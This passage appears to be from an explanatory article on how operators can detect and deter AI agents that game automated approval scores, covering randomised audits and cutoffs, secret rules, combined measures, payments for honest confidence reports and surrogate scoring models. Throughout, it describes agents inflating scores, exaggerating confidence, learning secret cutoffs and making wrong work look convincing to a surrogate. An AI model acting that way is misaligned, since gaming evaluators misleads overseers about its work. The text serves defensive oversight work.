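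| Rate it would report for Insurer 1's patients | 10% | 6.7% |
| Rate it would report for Insurer 2's patients | 17% | 13.7% |

Given the same patients, Insurer 1 would always report more diagnoses than Insurer 2, even though Insurer 2 looks worse on its reported rate and on the lower limit. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an insurer with a lower $\gamma$ always reports a higher rate for the same patients. A reviewer can therefore rank insurers without knowing the true rates or any value of $\gamma$.

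No two insurers cover the same patients at the same time, so the reviewer has to estimate what each insurer would have reported for the others' patients. This is a standard problem in causal inference, where researchers estimate a treatment's effect by comparing similar people who did and didn't receive it. Here the treatment is the patient's insurer. The reviewer trains a model to predict insurers' reports using each patient's characteristics and insurer, uses it to estimate what each insurer would report for the same patients, and ranks the insurers by the differences.

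### How well the ranking worked

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 20 agents, whose true ranking by willingness to game they knew. When agents' populations differed greatly, seven audits guided by the best causal method caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for the best of three anomaly detectors, which look for unusual records. Ranking agents by their reported rates alone did worse than choosing at random, because the agents most willing to game had the healthiest populations.

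The advantage disappeared when every agent had the same kind of population. The simulation also met all the method's assumptions by design, so it shows that the method can work but not how often real data will meet those assumptions.

They then applied the method to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, which pays healthcare providers for each service. They treated each state as one agent and compared diabetes diagnoses among 37,893 patients in 2019, adjusting for the patients' characteristics and 2018 diagnoses. Nobody knows which states gamed, so they checked whether the method's ranking of states correlated with 104 measures of each state's healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of upcoding.

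These correlations are weak evidence. The strongest was 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the other four weren't significant at the 5% level. With 104 comparisons, about five would reach that level by chance even if the ranking were meaningless. Reporting the strongest few of 104 results is also a form of the selection that replay is meant to catch, although Chang and colleagues state the number of comparisons and call the analysis exploratory. States also don't make diagnoses, and better care may uncover more real cases of diabetes.

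### Ranking agents in an approval system

An operator could also extend the method by replacing the diagnosis with "scored at least 80", but this is riskier than the original use because the method treats every remaining difference between agents as gaming. In an approval system, an agent that passes more often on the same work may be better at it, so the method could rank the best agent as the most suspect. It would be safer to compare how often each agent's items pass the ordinary evaluator but fail an independent one.

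The records must also include everything that affects both which agent gets an item and how likely it is to pass. If a dispatcher sends the hardest repairs to one agent on a hunch and nobody records the reason, the adjustment can't account for it. Each agent must also have handled some work of every kind. If one agent does all the insurance claims and another does all the software repairs, no statistical method can show how they would compare on the same work. An operator who controls the routing can solve both problems by assigning a small share of the work at random.

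Chang and colleagues warn that a ranking could lead to unfair accusations, especially against people or organisations with little power to answer them. They suggest running the ranking alongside existing audits for a while without acting on it. An operator can then check whether the audits find more gaming among the agents ranked near the top.

The ranking also doesn't measure how much gaming there is. If all the agents are copies of one model, or have copied the same trick from one another, they may all game their scores to the same extent and rank equally, just as they would if they were all honest.

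## Changing the approval rule once gaming is found

Fixing a flaw in the evaluator stops one trick, but agents still gain from clearing the threshold and may find another. To weaken that incentive, an operator has to change how scores lead to approval or use a score that agents can't easily influence. Much of the theory comes from strategic classification, a branch of machine learning about agents who know a decision rule and can, with some effort, change the features it uses. In most of its models, these changes don't affect true quality.

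### Auditing approved work at random

An operator can keep the cutoff, audit some approved work at random and penalise agents whose work fails. Let $V$ be what an agent gains from automatic approval compared with review, $a$ the chance of an audit and $F$ the penalty. If lying takes no effort and an audit always exposes it, a lie that gets work approved pays when

$$(1-a)V > aF, \quad\text{or}\quad a < \frac{V}{V+F}.$$

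Without a penalty, the operator would have to audit every approval to remove the incentive. Auditing 10% of approvals is enough only if the penalty is at least $9V$. Few software agents can pay a fine, but the operator can suspend an agent from automatic approval until it has lost nine approvals it would otherwise have had. This deters only agents that value future approvals and can't come back under another name.

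The formula follows from a model in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) of agencies that allocate services partly on what applicants report about themselves. The paper proves that with a fixed threshold, the best use of a limited number of audits is to spread them evenly over every approved applicant who could have gained by lying. If the agency audited some reports less than others, applicants would switch to lies that produced those reports.

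Uniform auditing seems to conflict with the earlier advice to sample more heavily just above the cutoff, but that advice was for measuring how much bad work gets through. Sampling more heavily there may also deter gaming better when every false point takes effort, because small lies are then the most tempting. Uniform auditing is better against agents that can claim 95 as easily as 80. For cases where only a fixed number of applicants can succeed, Estornell and colleagues show only that uniform auditing is close to the best policy.

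### Letting the chance of review fall gradually

Suppose the illustrative system reviews everything that scores below 70. Between 70 and 90, the chance of review falls from 100% to 10%, or 4.5 percentage points for each point of score. It stays at 10% above 90.

| Score | Skips review, cutoff at 80 | Skips review, graded rule | Gain from one more point, cutoff at 80 | Gain from one more point, graded rule |
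|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0% | 0% | 0 | $0.045V$ |
| 79 | 0% | 40.5% | $V$ | $0.045V$ |
| 80 | 100% | 45% | 0 | $0.045V$ |
| 89 | 100% | 85.5% | 0 | $0.045V$ |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

Under the graded rule, the most an agent can gain from one point falls by a factor of 22. The total gain hardly changes, since going from 70 to 90 is still worth $0.9V$. Whether the rule stops gaming therefore depends on how hard it is for the agent to add each false point.

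Suppose honest scores for the 10,000 outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If each false point costs an agent $0.1V$, agents lift about 1,000 items from the 70s to 80 under the cutoff, but no agent gains by inflating under the graded rule. If a false point costs only $0.03V$, less than the $0.045V$ the agent gains from it, agents inflate scores under the graded rule too. About 3,000 items that deserve between 60 and 90 end up at 90, compared with about 3,300 that would have been raised to 80 under the cutoff.

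The graded rule also does little against inflation that takes almost no effort. If agents add a confident summary to every item, and this raises each score by four points, about 400 more items skip review under the cutoff and about 360 more under the graded rule.

Reviewers would have about the same workload, checking 8,200 items instead of 8,000. They would spend some of their time on items that scored well, and about 225 items scoring in the 70s would skip review. But the operator would get a continuing audit. The rule picks items for review at random at each score from 70 up, so the reviewed items show how accurate the unreviewed ones are.

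Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that no agent has a reason to change its score if the chance of approval never rises faster than the effort needed to move the score. They measure a rule by its accuracy minus the effort that qualified agents waste on raising their scores. Under mild assumptions about effort, they prove that some rule meeting this condition does at least as well as any other.

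In one of their examples, half the agents are qualified, and passing for qualified costs an unqualified agent half the value of approval. Any fixed rule is right only half the time, because the unqualified agents copy the qualified ones. Approving everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't removes the reason to copy, and accuracy rises to 75%. The remaining errors are approvals of unqualified agents, which are the tradeoff for honest scores. The model has a single score and assumes that the operator knows what it costs agents to change it.

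### Drawing the cutoff at random

An operator can produce the same graded rule by drawing a separate cutoff for each item, uniformly at random between 70 and 90, and auditing 10% of the items that pass. An item that scores 80 then has a 50% chance of clearing its cutoff and a 45% chance of skipping review.

The draw has to come after submission, and it must stay the same if the agent resubmits the work. At a score of 75, 22.5% of items skip review. If each submission got a new draw, unchanged work with that score would have a 92% chance of skipping review within ten attempts. Drawing the cutoff once a month would also work poorly, since agents could work it out after a few days.

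Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best random choice among rules is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule. This is true almost by definition, since the random choice can put all its weight on the best fixed rule. They also argue that it is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are two equally good fixed rules that agents can't game at the same time. But their proof assumes that the agents' best response to a rule is also the one that causes the most errors. This isn't always true, because agents with good work sometimes have to raise their scores to pass, which prevents errors.

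The argument for randomizing the approval rule applies only weakly to cutoffs on a single score, because a score of 90 clears every cutoff up to 90. It applies better to choosing at random between two evaluators that check different things, because an agent with limited time can't prepare fully for both.

Random rules are also hard to keep to. Once a graded rule has stopped agents from inflating their scores, the operator is tempted to switch to a hard cutoff, which would give more accurate decisions until agents noticed the change. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule that beats every fixed one creates this temptation. Building the random draw into the software and logging every change to it helps operators resist. Braverman and Garg also note that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes. This is less of a problem when applicants who lose the draw get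 a competent review instead of a rejection.

Alternatively, they suggest making the score noisier and keeping a fixed cutoff, since an operator who never sees the precise score can't go back to using it. In some of their examples, this makes decisions more accurate once agents have responded. However, it also lets agents retry until a noisy score passes.

### Raising the standard to allow for falsification

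If inflating scores is costly for agents, the operator can set the cutoff above the quality needed. Suppose work deserves approval at a true quality of 70, and each false point costs $0.1V$, where $V$ is the value of approval to the agent. With a cutoff of 80, agents with work below 70 would have to spend more than $V$ to pass, so they don't inflate their scores. Agents with work between 70 and 80 inflate theirs and pass. Every approved item would then deserve approval, even though the spike in scores at 80 would look alarming.

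Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) show in *Test Design under Falsification* that the best possible test sets a stricter standard than the one the reviewer cares about and relies on good candidates to falsify their way up to it. They call this productive falsification. It wastes effort, since good work has to be inflated just to meet the higher standard.

The method becomes less effective as falsification gets cheaper. If each false point costs $0.02V$, the cutoff would have to be 120 on a scale that stops at 100. The best available rule sets it at 100 and lets some lower-scoring work through, so that bad work has nothing to gain by inflating. At a score of $s$ below 70, the chance of approval is

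$$1-0.02\,(100-s),$$

or zero if that is negative. This approves 38% of work that scores 69, 20% at 60 and none at 50. When falsification is cheaper still, the best rule can't approve even top scores every time. If it is free, the test is useless unless the operator can detect falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when falsification is cheap, because discounting a score in proportion to the apparent falsification restores some of the missing cost.

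These results require the operator to know what falsification costs agents and to commit to the rule. The theory also assumes that agents with good work inflate their scores and agents with bad work don't, even though both are exactly indifferent between the two choices. In practice, an operator would need to adjust the approval chances slightly so that each group prefers the choice the theory assigns it.

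### Keeping the rule secret

Keeping the cutoff secret can make good work fail if the cutoff already allows for inflation. In the example with a cutoff of 80 and a cost of $0.1V$ per point, suppose agents wrongly believe that the cutoff is 78. They inflate good work that deserves between 70 and 78 only to 78, so it fails. Work that deserves 78 or 79 also fails, because they don't inflate it at all. With evenly spread scores, the two cutoffs give different results for only 200 items, but the agents' mistake sends 1,000 good ones to review unnecessarily.

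Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the increase in errors from keeping a rule secret the "price of opacity". By their definitions, secrecy increases errors whenever the share of agents whose outcome it changes is more than twice the rule's error rate under full disclosure. Secrecy can also reduce errors, particularly if the operator's published rule was poor. In their experiments with loan requests, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn the rule from.

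Agents usually work out a secret approval rule before long. In Germany, volunteers pooled their data to work out the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. An agent that submits thousands of items and sees which ones pass can learn a fixed cutoff much faster.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that telling agents part of the rule can work better than telling them everything or nothing. In an example adapted from the paper, disguising bad work as good takes effort equivalent to $0.75V$, where $V$ is the value of approval. If agents know exactly which features the rule checks, faking them is worthwhile. If they know only that the operator uses one of two equally likely rules, and the disguise works under just one, the expected benefit of faking falls to $0.5V$, which is less than the effort it takes. Good work passes without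 any change.

What the operator tells agents must be true, and the operator has to know what the agents already believe. Finding the best amount to reveal can be computationally intractable, though Cohen and colleagues solve some simple cases. For a coding agent, a reasonable compromise might be to list the kinds of fault that matter but withhold the exact tests.

### Combining several measures

Requiring good scores on several measures helps only if raising them all takes more effort than raising one. Suppose a repair scores 70 on its tests and 70 from a judge model. If approval requires an average of 80, a persuasive summary might be enough to get the repair approved by raising the judge's score to 90. Requiring at least 80 on each measure prevents this, because a higher score from the judge can't make up for the low test score.

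Separate requirements also block more good work. If good work passes each of two measures 90% of the time and the measures' errors are independent, it passes both only 81% of the time. The more measures an operator adds, the more good work goes to reviewers.

The best approval rule depends on whether agents fake the measures or improve the work. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) shows that when agents can only fake the measures, the best procedure uses tests stricter than the true criteria, given in a fixed order. The strict tests keep out unqualified agents, and the fixed order makes it easier for qualified agents who would otherwise fail to pass. When agents can improve the work, testing the true criteria in random order can approve exactly the right agents, under fairly mild conditions. An operator who finds that a pile-up comes mostly from honest repairs should therefore hesitate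 before making the tests stricter.

### Paying for honest confidence reports

If the score is an agent's own confidence report and the operator controls payments, the operator can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in their contest for two places. In that contest, a scoring rule alone leaves crossing profitable whenever $b>\eta d^2$.

Compensated Proper Scoring (CPS), an existing method, subtracts the benefit of selection from the payment of any selected agent, then adds a proper scoring rule. Selection then brings no net benefit, so only the accuracy of the report affects what the agent receives.

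Zhou and colleagues developed the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM), which does the same but also charges each agent that takes a place for what the others lose, and credits it if its own material is relevant. Suppose there is one place, a rival reports 0.70, and an agent believes its own material has a 0.60 chance of being relevant. With a weight of 1 on the Brier score, the agent loses 0.01 under CPS by reporting just over 0.70. Under APSM, it also pays 0.70 for displacing the rival and gets back 0.60 on average, so it loses 0.11 in total.

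In the test where models could see a table of expected payoffs, both rules nearly eliminated the exaggeration:

| Payment rule | Eligible agents that crossed into the top two | Average distance from initial belief | Queries with the same ranked selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 75.3% | 0.325 | 0% |
| CPS | 2.1% | 0.007 | 92.5% |
| APSM | 0.8% | 0.014 | 85.5% |

APSM had slightly fewer crossings, but CPS selected the right agents in the right order more often. The models received a table with most of the arithmetic already done, so these results don't show how they would respond to a written description of either rule.

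Both rules require the operator to know how much an agent benefits from selection. In a simulation where a program chose the best report for each agent, a 5% error in the assumed benefit cut the share of correct selections from 100% to about 15% under CPS and 46.5% under APSM. The benefit was 1, so the error left 0.05 uncancelled, which is the value of $b$ in the earlier example, where agents gained by exaggerating any belief within 0.22 of the cutoff. By the same calculation, the charge in APSM narrows that range to about 0.07 for the lower of the two places. If the operator overestimates the benefit, winning a place becomes a net loss, and agents just above the cutoff gain by understating their confidence.

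Payments also become erratic when the operator audits few items. A 10% audit rate raised the variance fifteenfold in the web-search test and thirtyfold in a second test, where agents diagnosed database faults. In just over half of the rounds, the operator audited none of the six agents. Putting more weight on the scoring rule makes CPS more robust, but making that weight eight times larger multiplies the scoring rule's part of the variance by 64.

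With a fixed approval cutoff, no agent displaces another, so APSM has nothing to charge for. An operator could instead charge agents the cutoff for each approved item. If an agent paid 0.90 per approved item and earned 1 when an audit found the item correct, an agent that saw an 0.85 chance of its item being correct would expect to lose 0.05 by getting it approved. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this version.

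### When agents receive no payments

The payments in these experiments were numbers in a prompt, and the models tried to maximise them. An operator who buys an agent from a vendor usually can't pay it anything that affects its behaviour. If the agent's training made it seek approval, no payment offsets that. Lovén and Tarkoma's result then applies, and an operator who controls only approval must ignore the reports to keep every one of them honest.

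An operator who trains the agent can add the payments to the training reward, but must then estimate how strongly earlier training favoured approval. The 5% test suggests that a rough estimate won't be enough.

Suspension is a cruder substitute for payments that depend on the size of a misstatement, because one failed audit shows almost nothing about that size. An agent that honestly reports 0.90 will still be wrong one time in ten, so suspending agents after a single failure would punish honest ones. It is fairer to compare each agent's average report with its accuracy over many audits.

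Even with payments, both rules address only what an agent reports about finished work. They don't stop it from producing worse work, exploiting the evaluator or colluding with other agents.

### Using a score the agent does not write

An operator can avoid the reporting problem by having another model estimate whether the work is correct. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses an open-weight model as this surrogate. The surrogate receives the agent's task, the available tools and the proposed action, then outputs whether the action is correct. The score is the probability the surrogate assigns to "yes", which carries more information than a confidence figure it writes out.

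On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, the surrogate, a large model, had an AUROC of 0.825, meaning it scored a correct solution above a wrong one in 82.5% of pairs. The AUROC for the agent's own stated confidence was only 0.598. Across five other datasets, a smaller surrogate beat the agent's own assessment by just 0.022, and on one set of tool-use tasks it roughly matched the self-assessments of agents from two other model families. The method also works only when someone could judge the action by reading it.

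Using the surrogate as a gate improves the accuracy of what gets approved. On one set of tool-use tasks, accepting only the highest-scoring half raised accuracy from 37% to 52%. On another, a score that also included the probability the surrogate assigned to the agent's exact wording raised accuracy from 69% to 74%.

These agents had nothing to gain from a high score, so the results don't show whether the surrogate would stay accurate once agents optimised for it. It may not, because the agent writes the action that the surrogate reads and can make a wrong action look more convincing. Zhao and colleagues found that scores based on wording sometimes favoured wrong actions, because an ordinary default value looked more likely than the unusual value the task required. Agents can learn to exploit a predictable error like this during training.

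After each step, they also showed the agent a score combining the probability of "yes" with the scores based on wording. Success on a set of command-line tasks rose from 40% to 52%, significantly more than when the agent saw random numbers. The probability of "yes" by itself raised success only to 43%, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second benchmark, the combined score raised success from 60% to 73%, but random numbers worked just as well. Although the agent completed more tasks, seeing the score in an approval system would also let it learn which changes raise the score, so an operator may want to keep the score hidden.

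Before relying on a surrogate, an operator can test it by using it for best-of-$n$ selection and independently checking the quality of the chosen attempts. If the surrogate's scores keep rising with the number of attempts while true quality levels off or falls, agents could game it. An easier check is to score the chosen attempts with a second surrogate, from a different developer, that isn't used in the selection. If the second surrogate's scores stop rising while the first's continue to rise, the first may be open to gaming.

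### Trying a new rule on part of the work

An operator can test any of these changes by randomly assigning some work to the new rule and the rest to the old one, then auditing both. The comparison should use the share of bad work that skips review and the number of items reviewers have to read. A smaller pile-up of scores at 80 doesn't prove the new rule works, because agents may have moved to 90 or to another trick. The trial also needs to run long enough for agents to adapt, since a new rule can look accurate until they do.
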